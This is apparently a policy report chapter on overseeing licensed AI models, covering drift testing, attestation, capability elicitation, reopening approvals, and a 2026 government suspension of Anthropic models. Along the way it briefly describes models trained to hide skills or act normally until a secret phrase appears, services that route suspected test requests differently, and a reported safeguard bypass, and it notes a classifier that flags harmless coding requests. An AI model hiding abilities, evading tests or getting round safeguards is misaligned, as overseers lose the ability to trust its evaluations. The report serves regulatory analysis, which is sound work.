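A small change in accuracy takes many more prompts to detect than a change in wording. Suppose the approved version answers 84% of questions correctly and the authority wants to notice a fall to 82%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. If it asks each version a separate random set of questions, the number it needs per version is roughly:

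n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.02² ≈ 5,500

In the first bracket, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two scores, and 0.02 is the size of the fall. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. If 4% of the answers went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 1,200 questions would be enough. Some answers would change even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that when Chen and colleagues questioned the same version twice, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. It also criticises earlier studies of drift for not stating the smallest change they could detect.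 An authority should publish that figure for its own tests.

Anthropic's routing fault would have been very hard to find with an accuracy test. Suppose misrouted requests got correct answers 64% of the time instead of 84%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, and the authority would need more than 800,000 prompts per version to detect the drop. With 16% misrouted, it would need only about 2,200 per version, but it would have had to send them all during the worst hour.

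Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A daily test at the 5% significance level would produce about 18 a year for a model that never changed. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about one every three years, but the test in the first example would then need about 12,000 prompts per version.

When failures are rare, as when a safeguard almost never lets a dangerous request through, the authority has to decide how many trials without a failure are enough. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be 0.9999^n, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials. After that many trials without a failure, the authority could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. If one trial failed, it would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to say the same.

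Those trials would have to resemble real attacks, and 30,000 rewordings of one request would be much weaker evidence. Even at a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000, nearly 100 harmful requests would get through each day if people sent a million a day.

### What a test can miss

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to run their full pollution controls only during the test. An AI provider could similarly send suspected test requests to the approved model and all other requests to a cheaper one. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid recognisable patterns. An authority could also spread its requests over ordinary paid accounts. But testing safeguards means sending harmful requests, which are easy to spot whichever account they come from.

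Equal scores don't prove that two models are the same, because both could score 84% while failing different questions. Comparing full answers is a stricter test, but it covers only the prompts the tester chose. Someone could train a model to behave normally until a request contains a secret phrase, and it would pass any test that didn't include the phrase. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a service that passes in one period may be using a different model in the next.

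A failed test doesn't show that the model has become dangerous either, so it should only prompt an investigation, just as a test of a model's ancestry should.

### How regulators track software in cars

Vehicle regulators already approve products whose software changes after sale. UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicles that permit software updates, entered into force on 22 January 2021 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). The EU has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

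A manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a sound process for managing updates. The authority assesses the process and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify each software version, verify that nobody has altered it, work out whether an update affects any approved system, and keep records. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or a safe state.

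The software for an approved system can also have an identification number, the RXSWIN. In an example from UL, a certification company, the number for steering software begins with "RX79", because UN Regulation 79 governs steering, and continues with the manufacturer's code for that version of the software. An inspector can read the number electronically from the vehicle and compare it with the approval. Some details are still under discussion, and a document listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets a revised version of that regulation as not requiring a number for systems that the manufacturer doesn't plan to update.

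The number doesn't change with every update. The manufacturer first judges whether an update affects the approval, and it has to change the number when a software modification leads to an extended or new approval. A similar number for AI models would have the same weakness as letting developers screen their own changes, because a developer that wrongly classed an update as minor would keep the old number.

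The audited process would be more useful to an AI authority, which could check that a developer tests and records each update and can quickly restore the previous version. But an inspector could not read a served model's number as easily as a car's. The inspector can connect to the car itself, whereas the model's number would come from the developer's own server.

### Version pinning, change logs and attestation

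A licence could require three technical measures. Version pinning lets a customer keep using one dated version of a model. A change log records each change to the service. Attestation is cryptographic proof of what software is running. The table compares outside tests, logs and attestation as ways to detect unapproved changes.

| Change | Outside test | Change log | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
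| New weights | Likely to detect it if answers shift enough | Shows it if the developer is honest | Detects it |
| Edited system prompt | Detects it if it affects the test prompts | Shows it if the developer is honest | Detects it only if the proof covers the prompt |
| Weaker classifier | Needs harmful test requests | Shows it if the developer is honest | Detects it only if the proof covers the classifier |
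| Different routing | Often misses it if few requests are affected | Shows it if the developer is honest | Needs a proof for each answer |
| Lower numerical precision | Often detects it | Shows it if the developer is honest | Detects it if the file or software changed |
| Fault in approved software | Detects it only if it is frequent or obvious | Shows nothing until someone finds the fault | Misses it |

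Many developers already offer programmers pinned versions, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that customers can't in practice verify that a pinned version stays the same. Pinning wouldn't have protected Sonnet 4's users from the serving faults. Pinning can also keep a dangerous flaw in service, so a licence should let developers repair safeguards around a pinned model. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months. The authority would need the approved version for as long as the licence lasted, even after the developer stopped offering it to customers.

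A change log takes little work to keep, and a licence could require developers to record every change to the weights, prompt, safeguards, routing and serving software within hours. The authority could keep trade secrets out of the public version. OpenAI admitted that it had given too little detail about changes to GPT-4o in its release notes. A log can't include a fault that nobody has noticed, but it is more useful alongside outside tests. If the model's answers on those tests shift and the log shows no change, the authority knows to investigate.

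Attestation could show which model is running without revealing its weights. A secure processor computes a hash of the software and weights that a server loads, then signs the hash with a secret key. The authority checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Cai and others that evaluated such hardware for this purpose. The developer would also have to tie each answer to an attested server, because otherwise it could show the authority one machine and answer customers from another.

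Covering a whole service would be difficult. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each would need a working attestation system. The company that owns the servers also has a reason to cheat and physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors, including keys used to forge attestations.

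In principle, a developer could avoid relying on secure chips by proving mathematically that each answer came from the approved weights. These proofs are much too slow for a chatbot that handles millions of conversations. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. A 2024 system, zkLLM, could produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

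An authority could therefore start by requiring a change log and a preserved copy of the approved configuration, and by inspecting data centres. Inspectors could pick servers at random from those answering customers, hash the weights, and compare the hash, prompt, classifiers and routing rules with those of the approved configuration. They would have to inspect the cloud companies that serve the model as well as the developer.

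## Reopening an approval when new capabilities are found

Inspecting the servers can confirm that a developer still runs the weights the authority approved. But people keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable. They write better prompts, connect the model to tools, give it a memory, let it use more computation on each answer, or have it try many times and keep the best result. An authority could approve a model that seemed harmless and learn months later that the same weights can do something dangerous. It would need rules for when it may reopen the approval.

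### Gains without retraining

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and others made an early estimate that most such techniques improve a model as much as increasing its training compute more than fivefold. The figures apply to particular tasks, since a calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with translation, and the models in the study are now very old.

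Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a law covers models trained with more than 10^26. Someone then writes a scaffold worth five times the training compute:

5 × (5 × 10^25) = 2.5 × 10^26 operations

On the tasks where the scaffold helps, the model now performs like one trained with two and a half times the threshold compute. Its legal status hasn't changed, because writing a scaffold involves no training. An authority that used training compute to decide which models to review would never have reviewed it.

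The same scaffold would probably improve larger models too, so this model would still trail the frontier, but it would be dangerous if it could now help someone attack a power grid.

### One model, two scores

Newer measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that models must work out without instructions. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten commercial video games, scored so badly on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it passed 175,000 characters.

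OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model, but an outside organisation soon found a larger effect.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on games it doesn't publish. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and compacting conversations. The table shows the scores at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

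| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort in both harnesses. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098 for maximum effort.

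The adapter gave Astra no hints about the games. It helped the model remember what it had already worked out, so Astra must have been able to solve nearly all of them before anyone switched harness. The gap is weak evidence about dangerous skills, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. The same change of harness would probably matter much less on a test of single questions, where there is little to remember.

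Neither score is wrong. The Standard harness is useful for comparing developers on equal terms, but mixing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A licensing authority would care most about what users could get from the model, and OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products. If a licence had capped the score on some dangerous skill at 70%, a model with these results would have passed in the Standard harness but far exceeded the cap in the products customers use.

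### The limits of elicitation

A tester with only the Standard harness could easily have thought that Astra was near its limit. Raising effort from medium to high added 16.2 points, but the next two increases added only 4.5 and 3.4. Although a successful test proves that a model has an ability, a failed one may only mean that nobody found the right setup.

Trying more setups gets expensive. The 12 runs in the table tested one model on one benchmark and cost about $358,000 in total. An authority testing for ten dangerous skills would have to leave out most of the possible combinations of prompts, tools and effort settings.

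It also cannot list every tool in advance, because some models now make their own. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. Strands Agents, which publishes a harness for software developers, reports an even larger gain in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. It says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, against an official score of 30.16%. That is the supplier's own claim, and the comparison would be fair only if both runs used equivalent games.

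Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought the skill back without the password. But good demonstrations are hard to get if the model may be better at the skill than any available expert. The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had hidden the skills themselves.

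### How the NRC reopens a reactor approval

The NRC has a similar problem when experience reveals a hazard in a plant it has already licensed. It calls a new requirement for such a plant a backfit, and 10 CFR 50.109 limits when the NRC may impose one. The rule covers changes to a plant's design, equipment, procedures or organisation that follow from a new regulation or a new reading of an old one. The NRC must show that the backfit would substantially increase protection of the public or national security, and that the increase justifies the cost. It has to consider the operator's lost production, workers' exposure to radiation, and whether the added complexity might make the plant less safe.

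The NRC can put a price on radiation exposure. Its 2022 guidance values the avoidance of one person-rem, a unit of dose added up over everyone exposed, at $5,200. Suppose a change would cut the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 100,000, the accident would cause a total dose of 1 million person-rem, and the plant has 20 years left to run. The expected saving is:

10^-5 × 10^6 × 20 = 200 person-rem, or $1.04 million

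If the change cost $10 million, the NRC would need substantial other benefits, such as avoided property damage, to justify it.

The NRC doesn't have to justify the cost of a change when a plant fails to comply with its licence, the regulations or the operator's written commitments, when the plant needs the change to provide adequate protection, or when the NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection is adequate. Adequate protection is the minimum level of safety that the law demands. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because its wording could have let the agency consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC issued a corrected version the next year.

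### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame set fire to the foam sealing the opening. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Cables for safety systems meant to back each other up ran close together, so the fire disabled Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems. Operators kept the core covered with water from other pumps, and the accident released no harmful radiation.

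Fire was a familiar hazard, but the approved design had left equipment and its backup exposed to the same small fire. The NRC issued guidance in 1976 and negotiated improvements with each operator. Some operators resisted parts of the guidance, and in November 1980 the agency adopted a binding rule, 10 CFR 50.48 and Appendix R, for plants licensed before 1979. Operators had to protect at least one set of the equipment needed to shut down the reactor. For example, they could separate two sets of cables with a barrier that would withstand fire for three hours, or place them 20 feet apart with nothing flammable in between and install detectors and automatic fire suppression.

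The binding rule came more than five and a half years after the fire, even though the NRC didn't yet have to meet today's cost test, which dates from 1985. The agency moved faster after the Fukushima accident in Japan, but even that response took a year, which would be very slow for AI. In March 2012, it used the adequate-protection exception to order American operators to prepare portable equipment that could cool their reactors if a disaster cut off the power.

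### The 2026 proposal to limit design changes

Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design after construction has begun. The agency responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. According to POWER magazine, the proposal contains 17 reforms and is 553 pages long. The NRC estimates that the reforms would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, before discounting.

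The part on design changes covers plants that use a certified design or a manufacturing licence, which approves the production of reactors in a factory. It aims to set thresholds for changes that the NRC demands, and it would let builders alter some certified design descriptions without approval if the changes meet criteria like those in 50.59. But the proposal would also tighten the criteria by extending them to all the severe-accident features in the design documents. They currently cover only certain features meant to limit a severe accident after molten fuel has escaped the reactor vessel.

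The proposal was apparently not yet final at the start of December 2026. In October the NRC finalized a rule on reusing data from government reactor projects and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A final rule on licensing hearings followed in November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

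### Relying on an approval

Moving a reactor's foundations after they are poured is expensive, and a utility may need decades of electricity sales to recover its investment. If the NRC could demand any improvement at any time, few companies would build reactors. A regulator that could always correct its mistakes later might also be less careful in the first review.

AI developers have a weaker claim to this protection. They can add a classifier or withdraw a tool without rebuilding a physical plant, and they soon replace their models. Customers who build products on a model can lose money if it suddenly changes, but a guarantee of a few months would protect most of their plans.

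An authority could borrow the structure of 50.109. The licence would set limits on particular dangerous skills, and if new evidence showed that the model exceeded one, the authority could act without weighing the cost. If the model stayed within its limits, the authority would have to show that any extra precautions were worth the expense. Developers would then know which discoveries put their approval at risk.

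Applying the cost test to every discovery would be a mistake. The person-rem calculation works because engineers can estimate how often an accident will happen and how large a dose it will cause. Nobody can make similar estimates for a newly discovered ability to design a virus, so a developer could defeat most new requirements by pointing out that the authority had no reliable numbers.

The authority would also need something like the NRC's power to redefine adequate protection, because a licence can't set a limit on an ability that nobody has thought of. That power would make an approval less dependable. Requiring the authority to explain its reasons in writing and let an independent panel review them soon afterwards could reduce the uncertainty.

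A published scaffold may improve many models at once. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC reviewed fire protection across the industry, not just at one plant. An AI authority could likewise have developers test all their licensed models with the new scaffold and report the results, starting with the models closest to their limits.

### Scheduled and unscheduled reports

The table compares ways of bringing new findings to an authority. The first four come from the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. The last comes from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

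| Report | What triggers it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment by a licensed verifier | The calendar | At least every six months |
| Supplemental report by the verifier | The verifier decides that an earlier finding no longer holds | Within seven days of that decision |
| Extra assessment | The Under Secretary demands one, for example after a substantial modification | At any time |
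| Incident report by the developer | Theft of weights, serious harm, loss of control or certain deception by the model | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Updated risk report under the EU code | The case for accepting the model's risks weakens materially, for example because of new tools or better test methods | Within a reasonable time, or before release if the developer made the change |

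Scheduled assessments are easy to enforce, but a discovery made the day after one could go unassessed for six months. To fill this gap, the verifier must file a supplemental report when new information, "emergent model capabilities" or material changes to a model invalidate an earlier assessment. The verifier sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, explaining what has changed, whether catastrophe is imminent and what the developer should do. The developer has seven days to tell the verifier its plans, and the verifier has seven more to judge them. The developer must send the Under Secretary its response and the verifier's opinion within 21 days of receiving the report.

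The process could therefore take 28 days from the verifier's decision, and it doesn't by itself restrict the model. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

The seven days also start only when the verifier decides that its earlier finding has failed, not when someone discovers the new ability. Developers must give verifiers the information they ask for, but the bill's sections on reporting and verification don't require developers to volunteer new test results. A dangerous ability that has not yet caused harm doesn't count as an incident either. Large developers must summarise the risks from internal use every three months, which might reveal some discoveries, but much more slowly.

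Because verifiers weigh risks against benefits, a model could also become more dangerous without prompting a supplemental report. For example, a scaffold that makes a model much better at finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair those flaws, so a verifier could decide that its earlier finding still held.

Reactor law imposes a more direct duty to report. Under 10 CFR Part 21, an operator or supplier that learns of a defect in a safety component that could create a substantial hazard must notify the NRC, generally within two days of a responsible officer finding out. A similar rule for AI could require the developer and commercial scaffold makers to report any result that put a licensed model over a limit. Representative Trahan could add such a duty to her revision of the FRONTIER Act, which would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited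 by Lau and colleagues.

### Who would search, and how hard

Developers can test their models without safeguards, and they look hard for the cause when a low score embarrasses them. OpenAI's staff read through Sol's failed games, found the two settings and published a score three times as high. If Sol had done as badly on a test of building weapons, the result would have helped the company release it, and nobody would have had a commercial reason to check whether the harness had caused the low score.

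To counter this, an authority could require developers to test dangerous skills with at least the tools, settings and computation behind the best results they publish to market their models. The EU code has a related standard, under which testers should try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it could. The authority could also treat developers leniently when they report a new ability promptly, and penalise them if an outsider finds one with methods they already use in their products.

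Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence, including when new technology makes its methods obsolete, so it has reason to keep looking for new capabilities. But the developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it, so a verifier that searched much harder than its rivals might lose clients. The authority could assign verifiers itself, or set a minimum amount of testing for all of them.

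The regulator would also need its own testers, if only to check the verifiers' work, and experienced testers are hard to keep. According to FedScoop, NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people the agency had lost were its most senior and experienced.

Outsiders will probably find many of the new abilities, because far more people use a model than test it professionally. They can write a new scaffold for a served model without seeing its weights. But they usually can't find out what it would do with its safeguards off, and a developer may close their accounts for trying. An authority could pay rewards for verified discoveries, protect researchers who report them privately, and give a few trusted groups access to the model without its safeguards. It should keep a dangerous method confidential at first, because others could use it before the developer strengthens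 the safeguards.

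## Ordering a correction or a withdrawal

An authority that learns of a dangerous fault in a licensed model needs a way to get every copy corrected or withdrawn. Aviation authorities do this with airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or restrict every aircraft of a design in which they have found an unsafe condition.

### How an airworthiness directive works

The process usually starts when an airline, a manufacturer or an accident investigator reports a failure to the FAA. The agency's engineers decide whether the failure makes the aircraft unsafe, and whether the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. If so, the FAA issues a directive that specifies the affected models, the remedy and the deadline, which may be a date, a number of flight hours or the next take-off. It normally publishes a draft for comment, but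 in an emergency it sends the directive straight to the owners. The FAA issues several hundred directives in a typical year.

Nobody may fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply. An owner can ask the FAA to accept a different remedy or allow a flight to a place that can do the repair.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of that model until their operators had inspected them. It approved a detailed inspection procedure on 24 January, and airlines began flying the aircraft again two days later. A directive can prescribe too weak a remedy. After the first 737 MAX crash, in 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, and a second crash followed four months later, in 2019.

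Directives depend on three conditions. Aircraft built to one design are nearly identical, so a fault found in one is likely to be in the others. The FAA can look up the owner of each American aircraft in the register. The mechanic who does the repair signs the maintenance record, so an inspector can find out later who did the work and when.

A served AI model is easier to correct than a fleet of aircraft. The developer and its cloud partners control all the copies, so one change can reach every user overnight. But nobody outside the company has to sign off on the correction.

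### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that on 12 June Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

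In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough and had damaged the government's trust. Several sources said officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the 2 June executive order, which set up voluntary reviews of new models. According to the government, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

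A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern either. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

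These accounts disagree about whether the bypass opened up abilities that only Mythos had or allowed routine work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic's version is more specific because it names the models, and someone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. But Anthropic had a product to restore and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier, which suggests that the fault was fixable, but not that it was trivial.

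Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore it to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government could approve those organisations by name, whereas Fable was open to the public. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

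Anthropic says Fable's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company says government testers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong. But the 99% figure covers only one technique, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a new one.

### What an AI directive would need

Anthropic withdrew both models less than seven hours after receiving the letter. It then fixed the problem by changing a safeguard around the model and reported no change to the weights. An authority's power to order corrections should therefore cover classifiers, system prompts and routing rules, where developers can make repairs quickly.

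The ban on foreign users was based on export controls, which govern who may receive a technology, and involved no licence for the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The ban didn't match the danger officials described, because an American could have used the bypass as easily as a foreigner.

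Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns. Two weeks after the order, Wingrove and Metz wrote that it was still unclear what the company had been required to do. An airworthiness directive would have specified the fault and how to fix it.

The FAA can also write a directive for an engine or a part, which then covers every aircraft that carries it. If other companies' models could do the same things as Fable, as Anthropic claimed, an order against Anthropic alone did little to reduce the danger. An authority could have told all licensed developers to test for the same weakness, as it could when a new scaffold is published.

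The authority would need a measure of severity to decide when a bypass justifies an order. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could learn the method. Someone independent would have to do the scoring, because June's bypass would score low by Anthropic's account for what it added to existing tools, while officials who believed it had opened up Mythos's full abilities would have scored it high.

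### Models that nobody can recall

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, an order three days later would have achieved very little, because people who had downloaded the file could have kept using it without the new classifier. Unlike an airline, which wants its aircraft repaired, someone who wants a model for cyberattacks prefers the faulty version.

One response is to publish weights in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, and studied possible misuse in between. But in August two recent computer science graduates published their own re-creation of the largest version, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) still recommended staged release as one alternative to publishing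 a highly capable model's weights immediately.

Companies already release some closed models in stages. Anthropic first shared a Mythos model with a limited group in April 2026. About 200 firms had access by June, when Anthropic released Fable to the public with more safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

An authority could require the developer of an open-weight model to serve it from its own computers for three months before publishing the weights. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable within days of its release, so a trial period would probably catch some faults while the developer could still correct them. It would not catch abilities that people discovered after the trial ended.

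A delay can also give potential victims time to prepare. Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* that dangerous abilities will eventually spread anyway. She calls the time before they do an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to strengthen defences. Closed models lead open ones by a few months, which may be enough time to repair software, but Anthropic (2026) warns in its *Advanced AI Framework* that surveillance systems and stockpiles against biological attacks take years to build.

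In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights because it found too little evidence to justify doing so. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This approach avoids banning useful models because of speculative harms. But if the evidence comes from a model that people have already downloaded, the government can restrict only later releases.

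### Two designs for a suspension power

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if there wasn't time. The order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal would require a new finding.

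Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the risk. It could cover only certain users or uses, or apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

Politico revealed on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had circulated a draft bill under which a judge would decide whether to suspend a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for the suspension. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private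 draft, so it may change.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the suspension | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Harm that justifies it | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Possible causes | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by the model acting alone; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
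| When a court first considers the facts | After a final order | Before any suspension |
| Other federal agencies | May not suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk | May not suspend a model |

The FRONTIER Act would limit other agencies' actions only when those actions rest substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials who wanted to repeat June's order could avoid the limit by citing a different national security concern.

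Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called that month for the government to have the power to halt dangerous releases.

### Acting quickly and answering to a judge

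The main argument for letting the Secretary decide is speed. People can share a working bypass online within minutes, and AI agents can attack many computers overnight. The Secretary can also consult government testers and intelligence agencies, while few judges have assessed a language model.

The June case also shows why a developer might want a judge involved. The administration and Anthropic had been in a dispute since February over military use of Anthropic's models, and Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Officials complained about the company's attitude as well as the fault. A judge could have made the officials produce evidence of the danger. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

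The FRONTIER Act would require more explanation than Anthropic got in June, but its protection against a mistaken provisional order is weak. The developer could apply for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and decide within 30 days of the application. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the order was final. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order as short as that could begin and end without any judge considering whether the facts supported it.

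Anthropic's main argument might not have helped it under the bill either. The bill disregards risk from information already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic couldn't rely on that exception just because GPT-5.5 gave the same answers. The bill's definition of a weapons risk also excludes help that is "publicly available", so Anthropic could still argue that its model's help was, but the Secretary would decide first whether that was true.

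Courts can act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent enough. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. The government would still have to prepare a case while the model stayed online.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggested a compromise for imminent risks, in which the agency acts immediately but its order lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. Press accounts of the October draft don't mention this option. American aviation law has a similar check. When the FAA suspends an airline's or a pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether the emergency exists. The board must decide within five days.

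An AI authority could be allowed to suspend a model for 72 hours and be required to get a judge's approval for anything longer. A mistaken order would then leave users without the model for three days instead of as many as 45. The judge would probably have to rely heavily on the authority's experts at first, but the developer could present its own evidence before a longer suspension began.

### What users lose

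Sudden withdrawal harms people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling. Some businesses may not know they depend on a particular model, because their sales or programming software uses it in the background. Greenberg Traurig warned that some of these systems adopt the newest model automatically, and advised customers to check whether a replacement would need to be validated again or would break promises to their own clients. The June order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to find and repair security flaws.

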